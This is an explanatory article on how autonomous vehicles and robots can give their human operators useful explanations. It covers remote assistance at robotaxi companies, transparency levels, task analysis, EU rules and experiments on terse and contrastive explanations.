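# Explaining AI-driven autonomous systems to the people who operate them

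## Operators, autonomous systems and explanations

An autonomous system is a machine that senses its surroundings, chooses actions and carries them out without step-by-step human commands. Examples include robotaxis, warehouse robots, survey drones and crewless ships. Nearly all of these systems still depend on operators, the people who supervise, assist, work beside or take over from them. In February 2026, the robotaxi company Waymo had about 3,000 vehicles and, at any given time, about 70 operators on duty to answer the vehicles' requests for advice, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026).

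Operators have to judge from the outside whether to intervene in what a system is doing and how to answer any questions it sends them. An explanation is information about why the system did something or is about to do it, and it is useful to an operator if it improves those judgements. Providing useful explanations is hard, partly because the system's reasons can be difficult to determine and partly because the operator may have about a second to use them.

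### From sensors to steering

*Explainable Interface for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Kong, Xing and colleagues, 2024) divides the working part of an autonomous system into perception, localisation, prediction, decision and action. Take a car coming up behind a parked van. Perception turns camera images and radar returns into objects, such as the van and a cyclist beside it. Localisation places the car on a map, and prediction estimates where the cyclist will be in a few seconds. The decision stage, which engineers usually call planning, produces a plan to wait for the cyclist and then pull out. The action stage, or control, converts that plan into steering angles and brake pressure many times a second. The part of the system that chooses the actions is called the controller.

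If engineers wrote the planner by hand, they can inspect it to find the reason for an action. The planner gave each candidate path a penalty, and they can see that the path around the van got a higher penalty than waiting because it ran too close to the cyclist. The developers of a learned controller instead adjusted the numerical weights of a neural network, often millions or billions of them, until the outputs matched recorded driving or scored well in simulation. Anything the network has learned about cyclists is spread across a great many weights, so a person could read every one of them and still not know why the car waited. This is why such a system is commonly called a black box.

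Many vehicles combine the two, with learned perception feeding a hand-written planner. Their operators can get a clear explanation of the path but not of why the system classified something as a cyclist. When a single network converts images directly into steering, it may not represent the cyclist as a separate quantity that could be used in an explanation.

### Four kinds of operator

The safety driver, the person behind the wheel who must take over when the automation fails, has the least time to take in an explanation. California once required companies testing autonomous vehicles to report how long takeovers took (Dinges and Durisek, 2019, *Automated Vehicle Disengagement Reaction Time Compared to Human Brake Reaction Time*). Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles on takeovers, measuring the time from the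 alert to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. From 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers reported, they calculated an average of 1.14 seconds. Across 520 cases in the research literature, where simulators are common, the average was 2.72 seconds, and the means of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. A fair number of drivers need much longer than the mean. A person can read only four or five words in 1.14 seconds, so any longer explanation has to reach the safety driver before or after the emergency.

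A remote assistant has a little longer to respond. The assistant works in an office, viewing images from the vehicle and giving advice while it continues to drive itself. *When Stopping Fails* (2026), a paper on driverless cars that stop and need rescuing, distinguishes this job from teleoperation, in which the remote person takes a direct part in the driving. In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about remote assistance. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) replied that if one of Aurora's driverless trucks gets no answer, it performs a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. Waymo's reply, published together with Interiano's, puts the average wait for advice at "a matter of seconds" and adds that the vehicle resolves most of its requests for advice before an answer arrives.

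The line between advising and driving is not entirely clear. Tesla lets its staff drive a car remotely as a last resort, at up to 10 mph. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, criticizes all seven companies for refusing to disclose how often their remote assistants intervene, which leaves people outside the industry unable to tell how much the vehicles rely on them.

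Someone who supervises several machines has a different problem, because time spent on one is taken from the rest. The supervisor first needs to know which robot to look at, since a stuck robot can often wait a while. Fong, Thorpe and Baur (2003), in *Multi-Robot Remote Driving With Collaborative Control*, observed that performance deteriorates when an operator has to divide attention among robots. *FlyKites* (2025) considers one person working with a fleet of robots that explore an area with poor communications. A robot may need the person to identify a target or take over its controls, for example. Each request has a location, a priority and a minimum duration that the operator sets, and other robots must maintain an unbroken radio chain back to the operator throughout that time.

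A teammate shares a task with the machine and has time to talk with it. In *Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation* (2025), a robot asked a person to open a package with the scissors on the coffee table. The person replied that there were no scissors there, so the robot fetched some and the person opened the package. In a gift-wrapping task, the same system mistook a remark about tissue paper for one about ribbons, an error that a teammate has time to notice and correct. Firefighters may have less time to correct a robot. Verhagen (2026), in *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming*, designed a search robot with the Rotterdam Fire Brigade that proposes its next destination and explains why while driving there on its own.

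Real jobs don't always respect these boundaries. Zoox, another robotaxi company, has staff who both monitor the fleet and answer individual vehicles' requests.

### Collaborative control

The idea that a robot should be able to ask its operator questions goes back to Terrence Fong, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. Designers of remote-controlled robots had generally treated them as tools that obey human commands. *Collaborative Control* (Fong, 1999) proposed that the robot work as a peer, with the human as an "imprecise, limited source of information" alongside the robot's other noisy components. Fong (2001) developed the proposal into a working system in a doctoral thesis of the same title and tried it on several vehicles. "Collaborative control" now refers to any arrangement in which human and system share decisions and can ask each other for help.

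*Robot as Partner*, by Fong, Thorpe and Baur, gives the example of a robot whose range sensors disagree about whether something is in its way. A conventional robot can wait for the path to clear, look for a way round, or ignore the conflict and drive on. It may end up waiting forever, the detour may drain its battery, and driving on may wreck it. Under collaborative control, the robot can send the operator a camera image and ask whether it can drive on. The operator may see at a glance that the apparent obstacle is harmless.

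The implementation was modest by present standards, with about thirty types of message. Some of the robot's questions concerned its own safety and others the task, such as whether a moving figure in an image was an intruder. Each question had a priority, an expiry time and a required level of expertise, which the software used to choose which one to show a person who could attend to only one at a time. If no answer came, the robot could continue with more autonomy than before. Fong could therefore say that the scheme needs no time-critical response from the human, and for the same reason it suits a remote assistant much better than a safety driver.

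In a small user study, Fong and colleagues met most of the difficulties that later researchers would face. They had people explore a cluttered space with the robot and interviewed them about it. People gave different answers to the same question from the robot, and found questions without enough detail hard to answer. Novices reported that the dialogue helped them understand what problems the robot was having, while experts were less satisfied, mainly because they grew tired of answering. The interviews relied on self-report, so they show that novices felt they understood the robot but not whether they did.

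A robotaxi that queries a remote assistant is doing what Fong described twenty-five years earlier, now on public roads. Fong's obstacle example doesn't bring out the risk that a person's wrong answer can lead the machine to abandon a correct action. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), from the US transport safety investigators at the NTSB, gives preliminary findings on one such case. On January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped correctly for a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while children were boarding. Nobody was hurt. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

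All seven companies had assured Senator Edward J. Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, and his office rightly argues that the Austin case casts doubt on this. The assurance may still hold for advice to take an unsafe path. Waymo's letter describes a vehicle that refuses such a path, for instance one that a cyclist is about to enter. But in Austin the assistant supplied a wrong fact, and a check for obstacles is little protection against that. The investigators had not established why the assistant answered as they did. Still, the case shows that an operator answering a machine's question needs to know what the machine has already detected and what it will do with the answer.

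*PACT* (2026) treats each step of a robot's work for a person, over several days of interaction, as a choice between asking a question and acting. Variants that could ask generally inferred the person's intentions better than those that could not, and the gain came from asking selectively, when the robot had too little context to act reliably. The people in these experiments were simulated, however, so the experiments account for the weariness of Fong's experts only by weighing the number of questions against accuracy.

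### What the operator knows and what the system shows

Fong and colleagues warned that collaboration works badly unless each partner has an accurate model of what the other can do and how it will do it. Several overlapping terms describe this kind of model, and a made-up example can separate them. In this example, a delivery robot stops on a pavement in front of a puddle while its operator watches from an office.

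An operator's mental model is their understanding of how the robot works, which they use to predict what it will do. An operator who knows that the robot mistakes shiny ground for a hole can predict that it will stop at a polished metal plate. Situation awareness is perceiving what is happening in the current scene, understanding it and projecting what will happen next. For example, the operator sees a parent with a pushchair behind the robot, realises that the robot is blocking the way, and expects the parent to step into the road. An operator can have either one without the other. An observant new recruit, for instance, may well have good situation awareness without knowing how the robot works.

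Transparency is how much of the system's state, reasons and expectations the operator can see, and it comes in levels. A screen that marks the puddle in red as ground the robot won't cross adds transparency. An explanation makes sense of the red patch by adding that the depth sensor got no reading there and that the robot treats a missing reading as a drop. Verhagen makes a similar distinction between disclosing information and clarifying it. Interpretability is how much sense a person can make of the system's workings. The written rule "no depth reading means no ground" is easy to interpret, while a network that learned to stop at puddles from thousands of hours of driving is hard to interpret, even if the two robots behave identically.

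Many researchers use the terms transparency, interpretability, explainability and understandability differently, or as synonyms. Verhagen collected published definitions of all four and found that each had at some point been defined as how understandable the system is to humans. When a study reports that "transparency" helped operators, it is worth checking what the operators saw.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

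Suppose the delivery robot stopped because of the puddle while a pedestrian was walking towards it, and the operator's screen reads "Stopped to let a pedestrian pass". This explanation is plausible, meaning that it sounds right to a person, but it isn't faithful, because it doesn't give the reasons that actually produced the action. Replaying the scene shows that removing the puddle prevents the stop, while removing the pedestrian doesn't. An operator who believes the message will wait for the pedestrian to pass, but the robot still won't move. They will also form a false mental model of the robot and expect no trouble on a wet night with empty streets.

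An explanation can also be faithful to how a robot works but useless to its operator, as a long printout of sensor values and the calculations on them might be.

After-the-fact explanations are produced by a separate procedure once the controller has chosen its action. They can sound sensible without giving the real cause of the action, because the procedure can describe the scene without any access to that cause. Using natural language makes this easier. In *Natural Language Explanations in Human-Collaborative Systems*, Scalise, Rosenthal and Srinivasa (2017) favoured plain language because more and more of the people using robots are not computer scientists, but they cautioned that the richness of language makes good explanations hard to generate.

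Fluent sentences are no longer hard to generate. A vision-language model takes images and text and produces text. A vision-language-action model is a vision-language model further trained to output a robot's or vehicle's movements. Either can give a well-phrased reason for the stop at the puddle, but good phrasing is not evidence that the reason is the real one.

### Three tests

An explanation for an operator therefore has to do three things: describe the system accurately, improve the operator's understanding enough to predict what the system will do, and help the operator accept the system's choices when they are right and override them when they are wrong. Kong and colleagues sort evaluations along similar lines, into those of the model, the human and the team's task.

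An explanation can do well on one question and still fail the next. The true account of the puddle, given in terms of missing depth readings, might not help an operator understand what happened. A safety driver might understand the car very well and still react too slowly in the second or so available. The false story about the pedestrian would do no harm on a dry day, which is a good reason not to judge an explanation by a handful of successful interventions. Evidence on the second and third questions has to come from experiments with people, and these are scarce. Verhagen cites an estimate that fewer than 1% of studies in explainable AI empirically test how well their explanations work.

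## Finding out what the operator must decide

Asking people what a remote operator should see on the screen tends to produce a long list. Graf and Hussmann collected 80 information requirements from interviews with car industry professionals about remote driving, then cut them to 20, according to Wolf and Diermeyer's *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025). Such a list gives no reason to leave anything out, but starting from the operator's decisions does, because the operator can do without information that couldn't change any of them.

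### Goals, decisions, information and time

Goal-directed task analysis is a method for working out what information operators need, starting from their goals. Mica Endsley, the engineer who divided situation awareness into perceiving, understanding and projecting, developed it in aviation.

The analyst interviews experienced operators about what they are trying to achieve, not which buttons they press. A remote assistant's main goal might be to get a stopped vehicle moving again without putting anyone at risk. The analyst breaks this into subgoals, such as finding out what is blocking the vehicle and choosing a way past. For each subgoal, the analyst lists the decisions the operator has to make, worded as questions, and the information each decision depends on. The analyst sorts that information into what the operator has to perceive, understand and project, then asks other operators to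 check the whole hierarchy for gaps.

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives an example that fits the method well. A car reaches roadworks where the cones are in an unusual pattern, and it sends a remote assistant a question about which lane is closed. The assistant has to see the cones and the road beyond them, understand which lane the workers meant to close, and project whether the other lane stays open far enough for the car to use it.

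Analysts ignore the equipment that operators already have, so that the gaps in an old display don't carry over into the new one. With a learned controller, though, some of the information operators need is about the machine rather than the road, and they may not think to mention it. One check, borrowed from decision theory, is to ask of each item of information whether learning it could change the operator's choice. Suppose the car at the roadworks has detected only four of the six cones. That makes no difference if the car will simply take whichever lane the assistant names, but it matters a great deal if the car will then steer around only the cones it has detected.

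The goal hierarchy doesn't show how long the operator has for each decision, so the designer has to add that. A safety driver may have only a second or so. A stopped robotaxi can often wait longer, but its remote assistant may still be in a hurry. Waymo assesses its assistants on correctness and handling time, according to its letter to Senator Markey. Motional, another robotaxi company, tracks how long its staff take to connect to a vehicle and resolve a request. Under either measure, an explanation that takes ten seconds to read adds to the assistant's recorded time, even when the vehicle could safely wait.

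### Three levels of transparency

Jessie Chen and colleagues (2014), at the US Army Research Laboratory, adapted Endsley's three levels to describe what a machine should show its operator. They called the result situation awareness-based agent transparency. Level 1 covers what the system is doing, including its goal, plan and progress. Level 2 covers the system's reasoning and the constraints it is working under. Level 3 covers what the system predicts will happen, how likely its plan is to succeed and how uncertain the prediction is.

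Suppose a survey drone turns for home after photographing three of its five fields. A level 1 display would show the new course and the two remaining fields. A level 2 display would show that a headwind is draining the battery and that the drone has to land with at least 20% charge. A level 3 display would show that the drone will probably land in six minutes with 24% left, or with about 19% if the wind gets stronger.

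How much of this information the supervisor needs depends on the decision. Someone deciding whether to send the drone on to the fourth field needs both the battery forecast and the landing rule. A colleague who only has to clear the landing pad needs the arrival time but not the reasons. A task analysis may therefore call for level 3 without level 2, although researchers often present the levels as cumulative, with each display adding to the one below.

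Showing all three levels doesn't guarantee that the operator takes them in. In *Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration*, Li, Chiossi and colleagues (2025) distinguish transparency, which the designer controls, from the operator's awareness, which also depends on timing, attention and the demands of the task. They recommend showing little more than the current state when a task is familiar or urgent, and adding reasons and predictions when people are planning or lack experience. They base this advice on earlier research rather than their own experiment.

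Li and colleagues also number the levels differently, putting planned actions at level 3, whereas Chen and colleagues put intentions at level 1. A line on the screen showing a vehicle's planned path would count as level 3 in Li's scheme and level 1 in Chen's, so a finding that level 1 was enough means little without a description of what the operators saw.

### Remote driving and remote assistance compared

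Wolf and Diermeyer, at the Technical University of Munich, studied which information remote operators need and when they need it. They recruited nine experts with at least a year's experience of teleoperation. They randomly assigned five to consider remote driving and four to consider remote assistance, regardless of the experts' own specialities.

Each expert first described who does what from when a self-driving vehicle meets a problem until it drives on alone. Wolf and Diermeyer combined the answers into a twelve-step process. The vehicle recognises the problem and notifies the operator while bringing itself to a safe state. The operator connects, assesses the scene and chooses whether to drive the vehicle or assist it, subject to the vehicle's approval. Once the operator has dealt with the problem, the vehicle checks that it can drive itself again, the operator watches it for a while,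 and the two disconnect. The handovers to the operator and back to the vehicle remained unclear. For example, the operator might have to request control, or the vehicle might simply start waiting for commands.

The experts then rated 57 kinds of information, which Wolf and Diermeyer had compiled from more than 60 existing interfaces. They rated each one as irrelevant (0), nice to have (1) or necessary (2) at five stages of the process. For the stage when an assistant is helping a vehicle, the camera video, the vehicle's speed and an indication of who was in control all averaged 2.00. The vehicle's predicted path and any predicted collision averaged 1.75. Mileage, energy consumption, oil level and oil temperature got zero at every stage.

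Ratings were 0.22 points higher on average for remote driving than for remote assistance. Experts who considered remote driving put more weight on highlighting traffic signs, traffic lights and other road users, while those who considered remote assistance put more weight on maps and trip information. This makes sense if a remote driver has to steer through the scene and a remote assistant mostly has to understand where the vehicle is headed. The random assignment may have influenced the results, though. Wolf and Diermeyer suspect that the remote driving group had more people from passenger transport, which would explain its greater interest in talking to passengers.

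Two of the 57 items were classed as explainable AI, and the experts on remote assistance rated both low. An explanation averaged 0.50 at every stage and a confidence score averaged 0.75, so Wolf and Diermeyer left both out of the interface they later built. In remote driving, the rating for an explanation reached 1.40 during the handover from self-driving and fell to 0.60 once the person was driving.

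These figures are weak evidence that remote assistants can do without explanations. With four raters, an average of 0.50 could come from two experts who called an explanation nice to have, or from one who called it necessary. The experts rated "explanation" in general, without tying it to a particular decision. They were also rating permanent displays, whereas an assistant may need a reason only when a request arrives. The same experts gave 1.50 or more to the predicted path, predicted collisions and highlighted obstacles, all of which help a person understand what the vehicle is doing.

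Wolf and Diermeyer tested their interface online with 36 people, mostly young men, who clicked on photographs of a street to guide a vehicle about 50 metres. One version showed the same information throughout, while the other showed less when the vehicle was driving itself. People took 64.8 seconds on average with the reduced version, compared with 76.7 with the full one, and rated it 76.6 out of 100 on a standard usability scale, compared with 68.5. But everyone used the full version first and then repeated the same scenario with the reduced one, so practice could account for both improvements. A third of the participants noticed no difference between the versions.

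The test measured speed and usability, not whether people made good decisions. Wolf and Diermeyer left out the collision prediction because the photographs contained no moving road users and no possible collisions. The study therefore doesn't show whether this prediction, one of the experts' highest-rated items, would stop an assistant from sending a vehicle into danger.

### What remote assistants see today

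Robotaxi companies have published some details of their own tools. Waymo's assistants can watch live video from the car's exterior cameras, look at a 3D picture of what the car has detected, and rewind to see what led up to the request. They communicate with the car mainly through questions and answers. An assistant can also mark a lane as closed, ask the car to use a particular lane or, in the most complex cases, propose a path.

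The rewind function is important because assistants at Waymo don't monitor vehicles continuously. They take requests from a common pool, so each request begins with an unfamiliar scene. According to Waymo's letter, a car may ask for help even when it could confidently proceed without it. An assistant therefore can't assume that a car is in difficulty just because it asks for help.

Answering a question about cones requires staff to judge only the road, but other companies ask their staff to judge the vehicle's plan as well. According to Motional's letter, its vehicle stops and sends a description of the situation with a proposed plan. The agent can approve the plan or suggest another, such as two lane changes to get round a congested pick-up area. May Mobility's agents can approve choices that would take a vehicle outside its pre-approved behaviour. Zoox's tool shows its staff what the vehicle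 sees and hears and what it intends to do. A person asked to approve a plan may be tempted to accept it because it is already there.

Some of Motional's staff also have to decide whether to stop a vehicle that hasn't requested help. Motional's *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment* (2026) describes remote monitoring to check that driverless vehicles stay within the conditions the company has set for them, such as types of road and weather. If a vehicle unexpectedly encounters something outside those conditions, an agent can instruct it to bring itself to a safe state. The agent therefore needs to know which conditions the company has set, as well as what is happening around the vehicle.

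A task analysis can also go out of date. In 2022, about 90% of Motional's remote interactions concerned unusual stationary obstacles. By early 2026 the share had fallen to about 6%, because the vehicles had become better at changing lanes and avoiding obstacles. A screen designed for the decisions agents made in 2022 would suit few of the requests they receive now.

The companies' documents describe plenty of information at Chen and colleagues' level 1: what the vehicle has detected and, at Zoox and Motional, what it plans to do. The documents don't mention showing the assistant why the vehicle prefers its plan or how confident it is. The companies withheld many details as trade secrets, so their tools may well include such information.

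In the Austin school bus case, the prompt in the NTSB's account left out the decision that depended on the answer, which was whether the car should drive past the bus.

### What the rules require

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published guidance for machine learning systems that assist people or work in a team with them. The 2024 edition separates the explanations that engineers and investigators need from "operational explainability", which concerns people who use the system in their work, such as pilots and air traffic controllers. EASA asks developers to establish what explanation the user needs for each output that matters to their task. The explanation should help the user judge whether the output is appropriate, and its level of detail should suit the task, the situation and the user's expertise. Developers should also decide when the explanation appears, taking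 account of how urgent the situation is, and let the user ask for more. This comes close to requiring a task analysis, although the guidance is not law.

Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems classed as high-risk to make them transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret their output and use it appropriately. Providers must also supply instructions covering each system's capabilities, limitations and foreseeable risks. Article 14 requires a design that lets the people overseeing the system understand what it can and can't do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces. Neither article lists what a screen must contain, so a company still has to work out what information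 its operators need to do these things.

Neither article applies yet. Their chapter was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), it will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, in areas such as critical infrastructure and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI used as a safety component in a regulated product.

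Even then, the two articles won't apply directly to most of the machines that operators supervise. The Act's first annex lists product laws in two sections. Products covered by Section A have to meet the high-risk requirements directly. For products covered by Section B, the EU takes those requirements into account when it writes the rules for each sector. Road vehicles, drones and marine equipment have been in Section B from the start, and the 2026 regulation moved machinery, including industrial robots, there too, as *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains. Articles 13 and 14 therefore don't yet protect someone assisting a robotaxi, though they indicate what later rules may require.

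Companies in the United States set even some basic limits themselves. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that network delays varied among the seven companies that replied to Senator Markey, which suggests that each company decides how much delay is unsafe.

### A delivery vehicle behind a parked lorry

An invented example combines these points. A driverless delivery vehicle is travelling along a street with one lane in each direction and a centre line that drivers may cross to pass an obstruction. A lorry is standing in the vehicle's lane with its hazard lights flashing. The vehicle stops behind the lorry and, after 40 seconds, plans a path that uses the oncoming lane for about 30 metres, which would take about seven seconds at 15 km/h. Company rules forbid the vehicle to cross the centre line without approval, so it sends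 a remote assistant the request "Approve crossing the centre line to pass a parked lorry?"

The vehicle can safely wait for the answer, but traffic is building up behind it and drivers may start to overtake both vehicles. The company allows 30 seconds for a reply. If none comes, the vehicle stays where it is and the request goes to a second assistant. An approval lasts 20 seconds. If the vehicle hasn't found a gap in the oncoming traffic by then, it has to ask again, because the scene may have changed since the assistant approved the request.

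The assistant's goal is to get the vehicle past the lorry without endangering anyone or, if that isn't possible, to keep it where it is. To do this, the assistant has to make four decisions within the same 30 seconds.

| Decision | Questions to answer | Information needed |
|---|---|---|
| Will the lorry stay where it is? | Is it unloading or broken down, or is it queueing? | Video of the lorry and the road ahead, a replay of the past 40 seconds, and the vehicle's grounds for treating the lorry as parked |
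| Is there a reason not to pass? | Is anyone directing traffic? Could someone step out from behind the lorry? | Video to the front and sides, with the people and signs the vehicle has detected marked on it |
| Is the proposed path acceptable? | Is there enough room? Where does the vehicle rejoin its lane? | The path drawn over the video, and what the vehicle will do if something comes the other way |
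| What should the reply be? | Would it be better to wait or take another route? | The options available, the delay each would cause, and the time left to answer |

The reason the vehicle sent the request also affects where the assistant should look first. If the company rule is the only reason, the assistant can look over the whole scene. But if the vehicle's software also gives a fair chance that the lorry is queueing for a traffic light, the assistant should check that first. The wording of the request is then unhelpful, because it implies that the lorry has parked.

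The vehicle, rather than the assistant, has to judge the gap in the oncoming traffic, and it has to do so at the last moment. A car doing 50 km/h covers about 100 metres in the seven seconds the manoeuvre takes, so a road that looks clear when the assistant clicks "approve" may not be clear when the vehicle pulls out. The assistant needs to know that the vehicle will make this judgement, but doesn't need to know the speed and distance of every approaching car.

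Other information can come off the screen as well:

- tyre pressure, mileage and oil temperature
- the penalty scores of the paths that the planner rejected
- a map of which pixels most influenced the detection of the lorry
- the parcels on board and the rest of the delivery round

An engineer investigating a bad decision the next day might want some of these, but they wouldn't help the assistant choose an answer. Battery level would normally stay off the screen too. It would appear if the vehicle had only enough charge to wait another five minutes, because the assistant would then have a reason to prefer passing the lorry or sending someone to collect the vehicle.

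## Choosing what an explanation should say

A message should give the information needed for the decision at hand. The assistant looking at the parked lorry has four decisions to make, and a true statement about the vehicle may help with only one of them. For example, "A lorry is blocking the lane" explains why the vehicle stopped, but it doesn't help the assistant judge whether the lorry is about to move off.

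### Six kinds of content

The table gives one message of each kind for the delivery vehicle.

| Content | Sample message | What it helps the assistant judge |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | "Stopped because a lorry is blocking the lane." | Whether the vehicle has understood the scene |
| Goal | "Trying to reach the next delivery address." | Whether another route would do as well |
| Contrast | "Passing rather than waiting, because the lorry's hazard lights are on and it hasn't moved for 40 seconds." | Whether it would be better to wait |
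| Forecast | "Passing will take about seven seconds once there is a gap in the traffic." | Whether the proposed path is acceptable |
| Confidence | "70% likely to be parked, 30% likely to be queueing." | How carefully to check the lorry |
| What the operator could change | "If you mark the lorry as queueing, the vehicle will wait." | Which reply to give |

An explanation can answer "why?" with a cause or a goal, and each helps the operator notice different mistakes. For example, an operator who is told the cause of a vehicle's action can notice that it has mistaken a queue of traffic for a parked lorry, while knowing its goal can help them notice that it is heading for a customer who has cancelled.

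The last kind is a hypothetical, which describes what would happen if someone took a particular action. The prompt in the Austin school bus case did not include one, such as "If you answer no, the car will drive past the bus."

### A few causes or every possible fault

When people ask why something happened, they usually want to know why it happened rather than something else. Philosophers call the "something else" the foil, and they call an explanation that addresses it contrastive. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science and argued that AI researchers should build on these fields' findings about human explanation. For example, people rarely expect a full list of causes. They pick out one or two, and find a cause more satisfying than a statistic.

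Contrastive questions can also be easier to answer. *Explainable AI* (2017) draws on the philosopher Peter Lipton's point that the explainer needs to understand only the difference between the two cases, not every cause of the event. An explanation of why the delivery vehicle plans to pass rather than wait can leave out the delivery address, because it is the same either way.

Miller's survey focuses on everyday explanation, and a safety operator's needs can be different. Suppose the delivery vehicle stops in an empty street and reports weak braking. Overheated brakes, a fluid leak or a faulty sensor could each cause that reading. An everyday explanation would be the faulty sensor, if that is the most common cause, and the operator might then let the vehicle drive on with leaking brakes.

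In the everyday case, all the causes contributed to the event, and leaving some out does little harm. In the braking case, perhaps only one of the three possible causes is real and the vehicle can't determine which, so naming one is a guess. The operator needs to know every possibility that would call for a different response, and roughly how likely each one is. This is compatible with most of Miller's argument, since Miller objects to replacing causes with probabilities, but not to giving both. The list can still be short, because sensor faults with the same remedy can share a line.

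An explanation is sound if nothing in it is false, and complete if it leaves out nothing relevant to the operator's question. It can't include every cause, because the causes of any event go back indefinitely. "The brake sensor is faulty" is incomplete, and if the brakes are leaking it may be unsound as well. "The cause is a leak, overheating or a faulty sensor" is sound as long as the real cause is among the three.

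### Several short reasons for underwater vehicles

Operators of underwater vehicles often have to consider several possible reasons for a vehicle's behavior, because they can't see the vehicle and its messages arrive unreliably. *Explainable Autonomy* (Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues, 2018) describes a chat interface that answers operators' questions about such vehicles. An expert watched recordings of missions and explained aloud why the vehicle behaved as it did, and the researchers turned this commentary into a decision tree. When an operator asks "why?", the software compares the tree with the mission so far and lists the reasons that fit. It labels each one as high confidence (above 80%), medium (40% to 80%) or low.

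The method works with any controller because it doesn't use the controller's internal workings. For the same reason, its answers are an expert's reconstruction and could be wrong about why the vehicle acted as it did.

The experiment compared three styles of explanation. If an operator asked why a vehicle was spiralling upwards, a terse answer was that it was getting a GPS fix or moving to a safe depth. A detailed answer added that the fix was for the start of a survey, to improve the quality of the data. The 21 participants, in three groups of seven, all worked with software for underwater vehicles. One group saw several detailed reasons, another saw only the most likely reason in detail, and the third saw several terse reasons. All the participants watched three videos of an operator questioning the system and rated the explanations from 1 to 7. A separate questionnaire measured trust.

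| Style | Helped me understand how the vehicles work | Helped me understand what they were doing | Worth reading | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several detailed reasons | 5.05 | 5.57 | 5.76 | 77% |
| One detailed reason | 4.81 | 5.19 | 5.62 | 68% |
| Several terse reasons | 5.57 | 6.14 | 6.24 | 72% |

The terse list scored significantly higher than both other styles on the two questions about understanding. The differences in the last two columns were not significant. In the second video, the most likely reason changed between the operator's first and second questions. This affected the single-reason group most, probably because the system seemed inconsistent to them, whereas the other groups had already seen the alternative.

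Chiyah Garcia and colleagues describe the terse answers as having "low soundness", but by "soundness" they mean the amount of detail. The terse answers contained nothing false, so the result does not justify inaccurate explanations. It does suggest that experts can supply the detail themselves. Detailed and complete explanations had done best in the earlier research on song recommendations that inspired the study, where users needed no special knowledge.

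The evidence is still thin. Participants rated their own understanding, and nobody tested it. The analysis also appears to pool each person's ratings of the three videos, which would make the difference seem more certain than a sample of 21 people can justify. By the third video, the single-reason group gave the highest ratings for understanding how the vehicles work, so giving one detailed reason at a time may suit training better than it suits live missions.

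Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues reported in *Explain Yourself* (2018) that users had told them informally that phrases such as "it is likely" might lower their confidence in the system. Lower confidence may be appropriate when the system really is unsure.

### Contrastive explanations and the wrong foil

Winikoff (2026) tested Miller's advice more directly in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*. A BDI (belief-desire-intention) agent is a program that chooses its actions using explicit beliefs, goals and plans, so software can extract the reasons for an action directly from the program. Winikoff's example is an agent that fetches its own staff card to get coffee from the office kitchen. The full explanation for this action has six parts, including the goal of getting kitchen coffee, the fact that a colleague with a better machine is out, and a preference for kitchen coffee over the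 shop's.

To explain why it fetched its own card instead of a colleague's, the agent needs only two of the six reasons: it has its own card and prefers to use it. The software removes the reasons that don't affect the choice between the two cards. Across 1,000 randomly generated agents, the longer the full explanation was, the more this shortened it. Once the full explanation had more than about ten parts, the typical contrastive explanation hardly got any longer.

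Winikoff then ran an online experiment in which one group received full explanations, another received contrastive ones and a third received none. Excluding inattentive and inconsistent participants left 104 of 161 responses. Each participant read about six situations, three with a pancake-making robot and three with a search-and-rescue drone.

For both machines, trust was roughly half a point higher on a five-point scale with contrastive explanations than with full ones. When participants saw the two versions side by side, they preferred the contrastive one in two situations and the full one in two others, and had no significant preference in the last two.

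Neither kind of explanation produced more trust than no explanation. In two situations, people who read the full explanation were less likely to think the machine had done the right thing than people who read none. Winikoff suspects that long or complicated explanations put people off. The full explanations included some information people already knew, such as "I want to make pancakes" from a robot they knew was making pancakes.

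Both machines behaved sensibly throughout, so extra trust in them was justified. But the experiment can't show whether a contrastive explanation would help someone notice when a machine is behaving badly, which matters more to a safety operator.

The two situations in which people preferred the full version point to a weakness in the method. In one, the robot flipped a pancake with a spatula, and the contrastive explanation was that it had a spatula. That answers someone who expected the robot to toss the pancake, but someone wondering why it flipped the pancake just then needed to know that the first side was done. In the other, a drone that had agreed to guide a rescuer flew towards a charging station instead. Its contrastive explanation was that it wasn't yet at the charging station, which explains why it was flying there rather than already charging. Most people would surely have wanted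 to know why it had left the rescuer, but the explanation didn't mention that its battery was low.

If the software assumes the wrong foil (the alternative the operator is comparing the action with), it can leave out the one reason the operator needed. Winikoff recommends letting users state the foil themselves. If they don't, the software can keep every reason relevant to at least one plausible foil, which makes the answer longer but safer. The assistant who asks the delivery vehicle "why cross the line?" might mean "rather than wait" or "rather than take another street", and could click the one they meant.

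Once the operator has named a foil, a system with a conventional planner can test it. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) treats the question as a new constraint on the planner. If the operator asks "why not wait?", the planner has to produce the best plan that involves waiting. The operator can then compare the delays in that plan with those in the original, and the system doesn't need to model what they were thinking.

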